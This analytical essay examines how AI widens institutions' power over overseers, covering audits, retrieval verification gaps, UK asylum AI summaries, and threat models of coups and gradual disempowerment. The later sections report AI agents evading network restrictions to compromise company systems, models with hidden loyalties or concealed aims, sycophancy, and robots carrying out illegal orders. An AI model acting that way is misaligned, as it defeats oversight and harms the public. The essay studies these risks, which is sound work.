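# Checks on institutions that gain power through AI: audits, ombudsman offices, rotation and participatory bodies

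## What countervailing power is and what a check needs

Countervailing power is the ability of one group or body to limit what a stronger one can do. For example, a union can limit an employer by calling a strike, and a court can limit a ministry by annulling its orders. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term in 1952, though constitutions relied on the idea long before. The term has come back into use with artificial intelligence because an AI system can give the institution that runs it knowledge that outsiders cannot easily match, and can leave them dependent on the institution for services, income or advice.

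The institutional power at issue belongs to state bodies, such as benefit offices, police forces and ministries, and to the companies that build AI systems or sell access to them. Either can be an operator, which runs an AI system and decides how to use it. An overseer is any person or body outside the operator's chain of command whose task is to check it. The state is often both operator and overseer, which makes people uneasy. Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* describes a workshop in November 2024 where participants discussed eight possible sources of countervailing power over AI, including regulators, unions, the press and investors. Some objected to including government on the list. The British government had published 23 records under its scheme for disclosing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use.

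Four kinds of check recur in debates about how to restore the balance:

- An external audit is an examination of an organisation or system, against stated criteria, by a party outside it.
- An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints against an institution and usually can only recommend a remedy.
- Rotation is a rule that moves officials, auditors or suppliers out of a post after a fixed time.
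- A participatory body is a panel, council or assembly through which affected people or ordinary citizens take part in oversight, a setting to which Archon Fung and Erik Olin Wright later extended Galbraith's term.

### Galbraith's counterweights

Economists in Galbraith's day relied on competition alone to protect customers and workers. A firm that charged too much or paid too little would lose customers or workers to another firm. But by mid-century, three or four giant firms dominated many American industries and avoided undercutting one another, so by textbook logic nothing restrained them. In the central chapter of *American Capitalism*, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith argued that the restraint now came from a firm's customers and suppliers instead of its rivals.

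Galbraith's clearest case was steel. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers still worked twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, with a twenty-four-hour shift every two weeks when the day and night crews swapped. A worker could rarely move away and could not do without wages, so he accepted the company's terms. Galbraith credited the steel companies, more than any union leader, with bringing the United Steel Workers into being. Workers had a reason to organize because the companies held so much power over them, and a union could win them a share of the companies' monopoly profits.

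The same two motives drove the big retail chains. A chain could threaten to make the goods itself, give all its business to one supplier in return for a lower price, or keep a manufacturer unsure of its next order. Galbraith called countervailing power self-generating because power on one side of a market gives the other side an incentive to organise. He thought the distribution of American unions supported this. Unions were strong in cars, steel and rubber, where employers were strong. Farm workers had no significant union, but they kept trying to form one in California, where large growers did have power over their labour.

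Many economists disliked Galbraith's concept of countervailing power. On the day their annual meeting held a special session on his book, Galbraith overheard someone at lunch say it was time to "hear them kill off Galbraith". George Stigler, later a Nobel laureate, published a criticism in 1954, and Snyder (2008) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Countervailing Power* that the concept has stayed controversial since. Critics object that nothing guarantees that a counterweight will arise, or that it will serve the public if it does.

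Galbraith accepted that counterweights do not always arise. People need some capacity to organise before they can push back, and small house-builders, who bought their materials in small lots from powerful suppliers, never managed it. Car and oil companies escaped the retailers' power by controlling their own distribution. The mechanism also stops working altogether when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with a queue of buyers need not give way to any of them. Galbraith compared critics who dwelt on such exceptions to someone who finds one monopoly and concludes that competition does not exist. This is a fair defence of a general tendency, but it is not much help to people who face one of the exceptions.

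Countervailing power does not always serve the public. Suppose a jar of coffee would cost shoppers $4 under competition, but a monopolist can get $6 for it. If a large chain bargains for $1 of the $2 excess, the maker earns less and the chain earns more, but shoppers still pay $6 unless something forces the chain to pass on its saving. Galbraith thought competition did this, because almost anyone could open a shop, so the chains had to keep prices low. Later work suggests that this is a special case. Snyder reports models in which more countervailing power raises consumer prices. He also cites studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers won discounts only where suppliers competed, and not where they faced a monopoly and buyer power was most needed.

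*Countervailing Power* (Alexander, 2020) argues that two monopolists who face each other will soon notice that both gain by charging the public a monopoly price and dividing the proceeds. Alexander wrote for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns against exemptions of this kind, but evidence from American health care is also a problem for Galbraith's view. Several studies found lower hospital prices where a few insurers dominated the market, yet patients' premiums still went up. A counterweight can therefore curb a strong institution without helping anyone else. Whether it helps the people it is supposed to act for depends largely on whether it has to answer to them.

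In an early review, *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Meissner (1953) credited Galbraith with not trusting the balance to maintain itself, since Galbraith wanted government to strengthen the weaker side. But Meissner objected that power blocs commonly try to take over the government, and can then suppress whatever opposes them. The older, constitutional form of the idea starts from that danger. James Madison, in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), wanted rival powers inside the structure of government, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Audits, ombudsman offices, rotation rules and participatory bodies owe more to Madison than to Galbraith, because somebody has to design them and keep paying for them.

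### Delegation, patrols and alarms

A driver hears a grinding noise and takes the car to a garage, where the mechanic says the brakes need replacing. The driver cannot check this without learning the trade or paying someone else to look, and the mechanic earns more if the brakes are replaced. This is an example of the principal-agent problem. Magazinnik's university course *Introduction to the American Political Process* describes the problem as one in which a principal (here the driver) delegates a task to an agent (the mechanic) but cannot monitor the agent perfectly, because that is impossible or too expensive. The result is an information asymmetry: one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other cannot easily find out. The agent can then pad the bill or skimp on the work unnoticed, which economists call moral hazard.

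*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of these relationships in AI, in which society relies on governments, governments on AI laboratories, boards on executives, and users on developers. At every link, the people who decide may know more than the people who depend on them, and may have stronger reasons to proceed than to pause. An overseer helps, but it also adds a link. It may depend on the organisation it checks for information, access and expertise, and outsiders may struggle to judge how well it does its job. It also faces a verification gap, the difference between what the operator tells it and what it can confirm independently.

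*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a principal with limited time to find out what its agents are doing: police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, the legislature "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative, to catch and discourage violations (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). The manual's example is the yearly hearing at which members of Congress question agency heads about their budgets. In a fire-alarm system, the legislature sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, make accusations and seek a remedy, and then waits for complaints.

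The distinction answered the common complaint that Congress had neglected its duty to supervise the executive. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) restates the reply that a lack of visible patrolling does not prove a lack of control, because a legislature can count on affected groups to report misconduct, and the prospect of a report deters some of it.

Both methods have weak points. Patrols need staff, expertise and overseers who want to carry them out. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) found that congressional committees tend to give less of their attention to the executive branch when the president's party controls the chamber.

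Alarms are cheaper and reach further, but the people who raise them have a stake in the outcome and may not report the truth. Drawing on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, Bawn lists what can make such people believable: they went to some expense to complain, they would be penalised for lying, or the legislature knows that they share its goals. In the model, an organised group understands an agency's proposal without effort, while an unorganised one has to spend time and money to work out what it means. Some people cannot complain because they do not know that anything has happened to them. Britain's welfare department used a biased AI system to look for fraud in claims for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. Ibison counts this among the things that government kept hidden and that civil society groups and the press had to uncover.

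External audits are patrols, because the auditor chooses what to sample without waiting for a complaint. An ombudsman office is a fire alarm, because its work begins when a complaint arrives. In practice the two overlap. The Congressional Research Service's example of a fire alarm is the 2014 scandal over long waits at American veterans' hospitals, where patients had died while on waiting lists. CNN reported on it, but so did the inspector general of the veterans' department, whose office routinely carries out audits. Participatory bodies can work either way, depending on whether they choose their own subjects or take up what people bring them. Rotation limits how long anyone stays in a post. It does not detect problems, but is meant to keep officials from becoming entrenched and auditors from growing too close to the organisations they audit.

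### Four requirements

A check, whether patrol or alarm, needs information about what the institution is doing, independence from it, the skill to judge that information, and the power to make its findings matter.

A check needs information, independence, expertise and someone to act on its findings, as a restaurant hygiene inspection illustrates. If the owner lets the inspector into only the dining room, she can't report on the kitchen. If the owner pays her fee and decides whether to hire her again, she may see mould in the cold store and choose not to mention it. If she is honest and can inspect the whole building but doesn't know how cold a refrigerator should be, her inspection is still no use. And if she gets everything right but nobody acts on her report, customers fall ill just as they would have without her. An inspection that lacks any one of the four can therefore fail completely.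 It may even be worse than no inspection, because customers see the certificate on the wall and stop worrying.

Larger failures often happen because a check lacks one part. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples where the missing part was independence. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen signed off on Enron's books, and both firms collapsed. The aviation regulator left Boeing to check its own plane, the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that NASA assigns a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check software that could endanger astronauts, on the view that no single form of separation is enough.

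An overseer's need for skill is easy to overlook because access to evidence can be mistaken for understanding it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside overseer with the same logs would have needed at least as much expertise as these insiders to do better.

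The strongest power a check can have is binding power, the legal authority to stop or change a decision rather than only advise on it. A body without binding power may still get results if it can publish its findings, or if a court or legislature will act on them. Evaluators at the AI laboratories mostly lack binding power. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. A body must also use the power it has. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over the bank Credit Suisse, used much of it and voiced concerns for years, but it never took the strongest step available, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

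Rosenbacke and colleagues give a slightly different list: authority, information, independence and accountability. By accountability they mean that the person who could have said no has something to lose by keeping quiet. They treat time as a limit on all four, rightly, since a correct finding has no effect once the decision can't be undone. Skill is only implicit in their list, but for AI it should be listed separately. Participants at Ibison's workshop named two obstacles common to all eight sources of countervailing power. AI companies' secrecy leaves overseers short of information, and a lack of money prevents overseers from hiring people who understand the systems.

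The requirements also conflict with one another. An overseer loses some independence each time it has to rely on the operator for access or expertise. If this goes on long enough, the overseer is captured, meaning it comes to serve the party it should be checking.

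## How AI gives its operators an information advantage

AI tends to make overseers more dependent on what operators tell them. The operator learns more about the people it governs or serves, while outsiders learn less about how it makes decisions. AI systems also select and summarise the documents officials read, so even the official who signs a decision may not know what the system left out.

### What operators see

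Long before AI, governments knew more about citizens than citizens knew about them. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) lists what states hold: tax records, property registrations, identity documents and, increasingly, data on what people do online. Much of this long went unused because someone had to read it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of watching a population, since software can collect the data and predict which people to watch.

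Prediction gives the operator knowledge that the person being assessed may lack. A benefit claimant knows her own income and address, but the agency can know how her claim compares with a million others, and that one in twenty claims like hers turned out to be fraudulent. If she doesn't know about this figure, she can't explain why it doesn't apply to her.

*Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, distinguishes between states' use of AI to choose whom to investigate or help and their use of it in place of a judge's ruling. In Pennsylvania, for example, officials used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to determine which families needed child welfare services. American federal agencies already reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, as Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative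 Law's Fourth Settlement*.

### What outsiders cannot see

The private companies that build many of these tools can refuse to explain them by claiming that the details are trade secrets. *Democracy and Distrust* calls this "information insulation". Government departments also withhold information. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other searches and summarises official guidance on conditions in the applicant's country. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the ministry has refused to disclose the prompt (the written instructions the model follows) for the summaries. Neither tool appears in Britain's public register of algorithmic tools. The ministry says it assessed both tools for their effects on equality, but it has not published the assessments.

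Asylum applicants do not learn that officials are using AI on their cases. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the AI summary of it. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, has sought more information through freedom of information requests. According to its October 2026 press release, *New report*, officials routinely cite national security to refuse these requests.

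A law could force the Home Office to publish its prompt, but the model would still be hard to understand. Caputo writes that when a large AI model makes a decision, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity inside the network that people cannot yet interpret. An overseer can ask the model to explain its decision, but it may give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached that decision.

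### What reaches the person who signs

Many systems that help officials with long files use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes from them. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the official's question. It then scores each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, q·d / (|q||d|), where q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means a close match. The software keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring passages, and the model drafts its answer from only those.

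Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit because she can't stand for more than ten minutes. Her file holds 60 documents. The system retrieves the 12 that best match the question of whether she can work and passes the top five to the model. The five include a form on which she wrote that she cooks her own meals and an old assessment that found her fit for light duties. A specialist's letter about her blood pressure on standing supports her claim, but it doesn't mention work, so the system ranks it ninth. The model drafts a refusal that cites all five documents correctly. The official checks two of the citations, finds them accurate and signs the refusal.

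Every statement in the draft is true. The official can confirm that five documents support a refusal, but she would have to read the other 55 to confirm that none contradicts it, and the agency bought the system to spare her that work. This verification gap exists inside the operator's own office, and it is wider for a tribunal or auditor who receives only the decision and the cited documents. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) gives similar examples, in which a reviewer who checked only the final answers would have accepted all of them, although the system had also retrieved statements that conflicted with them.

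The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) offers some evidence from pilots in 2024. Officials with AI summaries spent 23 minutes less on interview transcripts than a comparison group, a reduction of 32%. Reviewers who sampled the decisions found similar quality in both groups, and no official interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced a decision. But the summaries gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. In a survey that drew only 26 replies, 42% said that the summaries contained the right amount of information.

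The pilot's reassuring result on quality came after specialists had checked every summary before officials could use it, and had removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Live use began in April 2026, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked, or 22%, failed. The ministry hasn't published its marking form, so its standard may differ from the pilot's. Both tools run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since surpassed several times, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

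The ministry responds that a person always decides. Alex Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If officials do this carefully, a bad summary can do little harm, and some in the pilot used summaries only to refresh their memory. But the 23 minutes saved probably come from spending less time on the evidence, and Alsherif and Deen note that nothing requires officials to check a summary against the transcript.

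### The Chancellor Trap

Officials can lose control of decisions in this way while keeping their formal authority. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares them to China's emperors, who kept the right to decide everything but could not read every report from a vast territory. Ministers and secretaries read the reports for them, and so gained much of the power to govern. Niu matches each of three historical episodes with a feature of modern AI.

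In the late Qin dynasty, in the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to revolt but did not know which officials would obey him. He brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some called it a horse and some called it a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who had called it a deer prosecuted, and from then on the officials were terrified of him.

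Niu argues that the chancellor Zhao Gao penalized dissent, and that developers can do something similar when they train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training pushes the model to agree with users who are wrong, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. The parallel is loose, because Zhao Gao's followers contradicted the emperor to please the chancellor, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with the person it is answering. In both cases, though, the person in charge hears less of the truth because telling it carries a penalty.

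In the eighth century, the Tang court needed to get military orders to distant commanders faster than the civil service could carry them. After the An Lushan rebellion, emperors gave this job to palace eunuchs, who became known as Commissioners for Privy Affairs. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, so they could influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, if a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, he could not have considered it when deciding. Niu sees the same power in the ranking step of a retrieval system, which may place an unorthodox legal argument so far from a standard question that no official ever sees it. Like the eunuchs, the people who set up the scoring formula may have ambitions of their own.

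In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he alone would hold executive power. This left one man with more paperwork than he could handle, and the court came to depend on a Grand Secretariat, whose members attached a suggested reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but approving one was much quicker than working out the problem again and writing a new answer, so he usually accepted the draft.

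This most closely describes the official in the benefit office. Niu adds that the risk of blame also encourages her to follow the system, because she is responsible if she overrides it wrongly but can point to the system if she follows it and it is wrong. Niu's legal example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which an American lawyer filed a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The court punished the lawyer, which suggests that blaming the system does not always work.

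### Fewer recorded failures

Niu also tests whether countries have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as they digitise, as they should if digitised administrations deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. The study covers ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu takes the failures from the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports and other public sources, and measures digitisation with a United Nations index of online government services. Niu pairs each year's incidents with the previous year's index, which leaves 80 country-years. The regression compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as language, cannot explain the result.

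More digitised administration was associated with fewer recorded incidents (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). The index runs from 0 to 1, and a rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database contained any incident for that country and year. With so few countries, the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It is significant at 5% in a logistic version of the model, but that version uses only six countries and 48 country-years, because the other four countries had either an incident every year or none at all.

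Niu found almost no link with the number of incidents per head (−0.018, standard error 0.124), and concludes that digitisation affects whether failures surface at all, rather than their scale once they do. The regression for the rate does not quite support this, because it also includes country-years without any incident. Caution is also warranted because the UN publishes its index only every second year, so about half of the yearly values are not new measurements. The database also includes failures at private companies, which a well-run ministry has no obvious way to keep out of the news.

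A simpler explanation is that digitised states are safer. Good administrators may catch errors early and leave the press with nothing to report. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, and the reason is easy to see in a formula:

P(recorded failure) = P(failure) × P(publicity, given a failure)

The database records only failures that become public. It would show failures in 20% of years if they occurred in 40% of years and became public in half of those years, or if they occurred in 20% of years and always became public. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to count failures without relying on complaints or headlines, for instance by deciding a random sample of cases again from scratch. Niu instead cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where harm built up for years in highly digitised states. These examples show that an absence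 of reported failures can mislead, but not how often it does.

### Auditing what a system left out

Niu's main remedy is a right to audit "negative provenance", the record of what a system excluded. For every important decision, the system would save a list of the documents the model read, those the search found but the ranking dropped, and any passages cut for length. Each exclusion would carry its score and a standard reason, such as duplication or age. The system would also save the question, the cut-off scores and the version of the document collection.

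In the disability case, the list would show the specialist's letter in ninth place, dropped because the model received only five documents. The official might still overlook it. But an auditor with the lists from 2,000 refusals could count how often specialists' letters fall below the cut-off, a pattern that nobody could spot from one file. The auditor would not need access to the model's internals, so the supplier would have less excuse to claim trade secrecy.

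The list also has a gap, because it covers only the 12 documents that the search found and leaves out the other 48. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) calls a miss at this stage irrecoverable, because the model can't use a document that it never receives. An auditor could read all 60 documents, but with a large archive the auditor has to draw a random sample of the rejected passages and ask people to judge them. If none of 300 sampled passages is relevant, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the rejected passages are relevant. In an archive of a million passages, the search could still have missed nearly 10,000 relevant ones.

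Small samples can badly mislead auditors. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations, and measured a near-zero rate of omissions. This could have meant that the scribes left little out or that the checking method missed omissions. A panel of AI models had dismissed many suspected omissions. A second check of 40 dismissals found that the panel had made a quarter of them because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A trial run with 15 dismissals had found no such cases. Auditors who want to use AI for this work face a further problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI checkers tend to miss omissions from clinical notes, although they can confirm what the notes contain.

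Even a good list doesn't help if officials don't open it, so Niu would require them to inspect the evidence or write down their reasons before approving a high-stakes draft. Niu expects that governments would have to impose this through regulation or software purchasing terms, because companies profit from speed.

### The case that AI makes administration easier to inspect

AI can also reduce an operator's information advantage, and Caputo makes a detailed case that it should. Software can log every document that it scored and rejected, while a caseworker who skims a file keeps no record of the pages she skipped and may not remember them. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" for how well a state can read its society. Caputo uses "scrutability" for the reverse, how well outsiders can understand the state.

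Caputo's argument starts from the premise that human reasoning is hard to observe. Psychologists have found that people often misreport what influenced their judgements, so the reasons an examiner gives for refusing a claim may not be the real ones. Since courts could not observe officials' reasoning directly, they required records, written reasons and replies to objections. These requirements have accumulated. US regulators recently took three years to change one number in the air quality standard for fine particles, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. A judge can check that officials followed every step, but will struggle to tell whether they got the number right.

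Auditors can test software more directly than they can test a human examiner. They can run a thousand old cases through it, change only the applicants' nationality and run them again, whereas an examiner would remember the first round. A successful appeal against one biased examiner among several thousand changes one decision and may not change the examiner's behavior, but if a court orders an agency to fix a shared system, the fix applies to every later case. However, a fault in a shared system also affects every case until somebody finds it.

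Caputo doesn't think logs alone will achieve this. Each agency would have to keep a dossier on every AI system it relied on for rules or individual decisions, recording the system's purpose, data, test results, changes and responsible officials, and anything the supplier refused to reveal. If an update significantly changed the outcomes or the factors behind them, the agency would have to announce and explain it. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put the system through proper audits, though challengers could use the dossier to prove a specific flaw. Such records also help to expose rubber-stamping, because timestamps can show that an official approved drafts faster than anyone could read them.

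All this depends on who can read the records. A log that only the operator can open adds to the operator's information advantage, and the Home Office's refusal to publish even its prompt suggests that operators will not disclose information voluntarily. Caputo would let courts and challengers' experts examine trade secrets under confidentiality orders, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions about people's rights.

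Caputo says the argument fails unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. There is some hope of this, because one well-designed test can cover millions of decisions. But if more complex models need correspondingly more auditing, the dossier just adds paperwork. It is still only a proposal, so there are no figures yet to show how the cost would grow.

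## How AI changes who depends on whom

An operator that knows far more than its overseers may still need other people to carry out its decisions. A president who wants to close the legislature needs soldiers who will carry out the order. A ministry needs officials to send its letters, and a company needs staff to build its products and customers to buy them. Because these people can refuse, whoever is in charge has a reason to keep them willing. If AI systems can do their work, that reason weakens, even if no law changes.

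Institutions need people's labour, taxes and compliance, and this need restrains them even when nobody intends it to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this restraint from more visible ones, such as voting and boycotts, which people use deliberately to change what an institution does. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unintended restraint matters more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. For example, states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. This part of the argument rests on history, but the claim that states will neglect people they no longer need is a forecast.

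### How automation weakens refusal

Suppose a plan to seize power needs 100 officers to obey and keep quiet. Each has a 2% chance of refusing and warning someone, independently of the others, and one warning is enough to stop the plan. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If machines replace 90 of the officers, the chance that the remaining 10 all go along is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

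Real officers do not decide independently. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) notes that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, so a plotter there would have a less than 13% chance of success. But replacing most of the soldiers with obedient machines would remove most of the people who hold those expectations.

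Officials can refuse more quietly, by working slowly, asking for an order in writing or telling a journalist. If a government wanted tax investigations into 5,000 opposition donors and had 40 investigators who could each handle 25 cases a year, the job would take five years and all 40 would know about it. Software might open every case in an afternoon, with only a few people aware of the reason. Forethought points out that governments often hold legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use these powers against chosen targets. Selective enforcement of this kind needs much less advanced AI than a robot army does, and government agencies already use AI to choose whom to investigate.

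A strike works because the employer loses money while the work stops. Galbraith's steelworkers could win shorter hours because a mill without workers made no steel. If an AI system kept two-thirds of a company's output going, the company would lose about a third as much each day and could hold out three times as long. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that leaders of large undertakings have always had to persuade many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run.

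Taxpayers and customers have power because they have money, and most of them get it from work. Kulveit and colleagues report that American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI took over enough work to push wages down, households would have less to withhold from a company they disliked, and the state would lose less revenue when they were poor. Labour's share has stayed steady, which is evidence that technology doesn't usually weaken households in this way. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work.

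### AI-enabled coups

The Forethought report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. It describes three ways they could help a small group, or even one person, take over a state. All three require much more capable AI than existed in April 2025, when the report came out, and two also require governments and armies to rely heavily on AI.

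An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because governments and armies would face pressure to make such systems follow the law. But leaders have real authority, and its limits are hard to write down. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

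An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. Forethought thinks the person most likely to plant one is a senior executive at the company that builds the system. If AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, one generation could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next without any engineer noticing. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims until they can act on them. As of 2025 this deception was basic and easy to detect, so the experiments show that people can create hidden loyalties, but not that the loyalties would survive serious testing.

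The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a handful of people control AI far stronger than anyone else's. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought argues that this delay will matter much more if AI begins to speed up AI research, because models a few months apart could then differ greatly in ability. Auditors with weaker tools might be unable to find a hidden loyalty in a stronger system, which would widen the verification gap.

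To counter these dangers, Forethought proposes rules about what AI systems may do:

- They should follow the law, and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty or get round a company's security.
- Government systems should not serve a party's interests.
- No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- Armies should develop their systems with AI from several independent suppliers.

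AI companies would enforce the rules through training and by having reviewers examine logs afterwards, since a plot spread over many sessions can look like ordinary lobbying in any one of them. Independent auditors would have access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, its training code. Security measures would have to protect against the company's own senior executives. Forethought also wants companies to disclose what their systems can do and to share powerful ones with auditors and several branches of government, including legislatures.

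A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards beforehand. Forethought accepts that this is true of many safeguards, but replies that some can't be undone without other people's consent, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. This is a reasonable case for building the safeguards early, while nobody knows who would gain from their absence. It is less convincing for the military rules, because a robot that can refuse an illegal order must judge what is illegal, and commanders may not trust it to. 80,000 Hours also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

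### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their institutions without anyone plotting to take it. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so it either gives up the approvals or loses business. States face similar pressure from other states. As companies replace workers with AI, wages make up less of the economy and profits more, and companies can spend some of the profits on lobbying for laws that favour replacing more. Politicians who might have resisted by then depend on these companies for revenue. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people's living standards rise while their influence over the economy and the state shrinks.

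Drago and Laine's The Intelligence Curse (2025) focuses on financial incentives. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens because it does not need to tax their earnings. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on the incentives of governments and companies. They suggest that one sign of this would be rich countries relying on AI companies for revenue about as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. By comparison, taxes on all companies supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 among OECD members, which are mostly rich countries.

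The test has a limitation, since Norway passes the revenue mark and is one of the world's best-governed countries. Rulers of equally wealthy oil states have treated their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned just over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while the infant death rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

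Norway had a working democracy, honest officials and an active press before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after an oil discovery, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives established democracies some reason for hope. Drago and Laine argue, however, that oil states still need some workers and will need a wider range of them when the oil runs out, whereas AI keeps improving and does not run out. They also doubt that revolt would remain a threat to a government that could use AI to spot it early. Both arguments depend on AI being able to replace nearly all workers. If it can't, the evidence from oil states suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

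The 80,000 Hours profile combines the fast and slow routes. Power grabs make it easier to get rich, great wealth buys political influence, and both are easier if ordinary people can't tell what is happening. People may come to rely on AI advisers to explain a world that changes too fast to follow, and those advisers might favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked. The profile calls this last part the least studied, and presents all of it as a risk worth preparing for instead of a prediction.

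There is little in these accounts about people who fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, lost wages lead to lost votes and lost votes to lower wages, but nobody forms a movement, and no government changes course because the public is frightened. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. Customers who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may act years before it could.

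Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that resistance in one area tends to fail because pressure returns from another. For instance, voters may pass a law to protect jobs, and companies may then use their profits to get it repealed. Jedlička is right that this is too simple, since unions and parties have won such fights before. But they won them with strikes, votes and taxes, so the objection is strongest for the next few years, while most people still have work to withhold, and weaker once they do not.

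### Dependence on suppliers

When governments use AI to do the work of staff, they come to depend on the companies that supply it. An agency that has built its work around one model must rewrite its instructions, test them again and retrain its officials before it can use another, a problem economists call lock-in. Suppose a rival supplier offers the same service for $2 million a year, and switching would cost $3 million. Over three years, the agency would save money by switching only if its present supplier charged more than $3 million a year. The supplier could also use this advantage to insist on worse terms, such as less access for auditors.

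Lock-in gets worse as an agency loses the ability to do the work itself. If it stops hiring trainee caseworkers, many of the staff who can assess a claim without AI will have left in ten or fifteen years. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to cut training even before AI can do the job, because there is little point in preparing people for work that will soon disappear. Without these skills, the agency would have no fallback if its supplier withdrew, and its remaining staff would find it harder to notice the model's errors.

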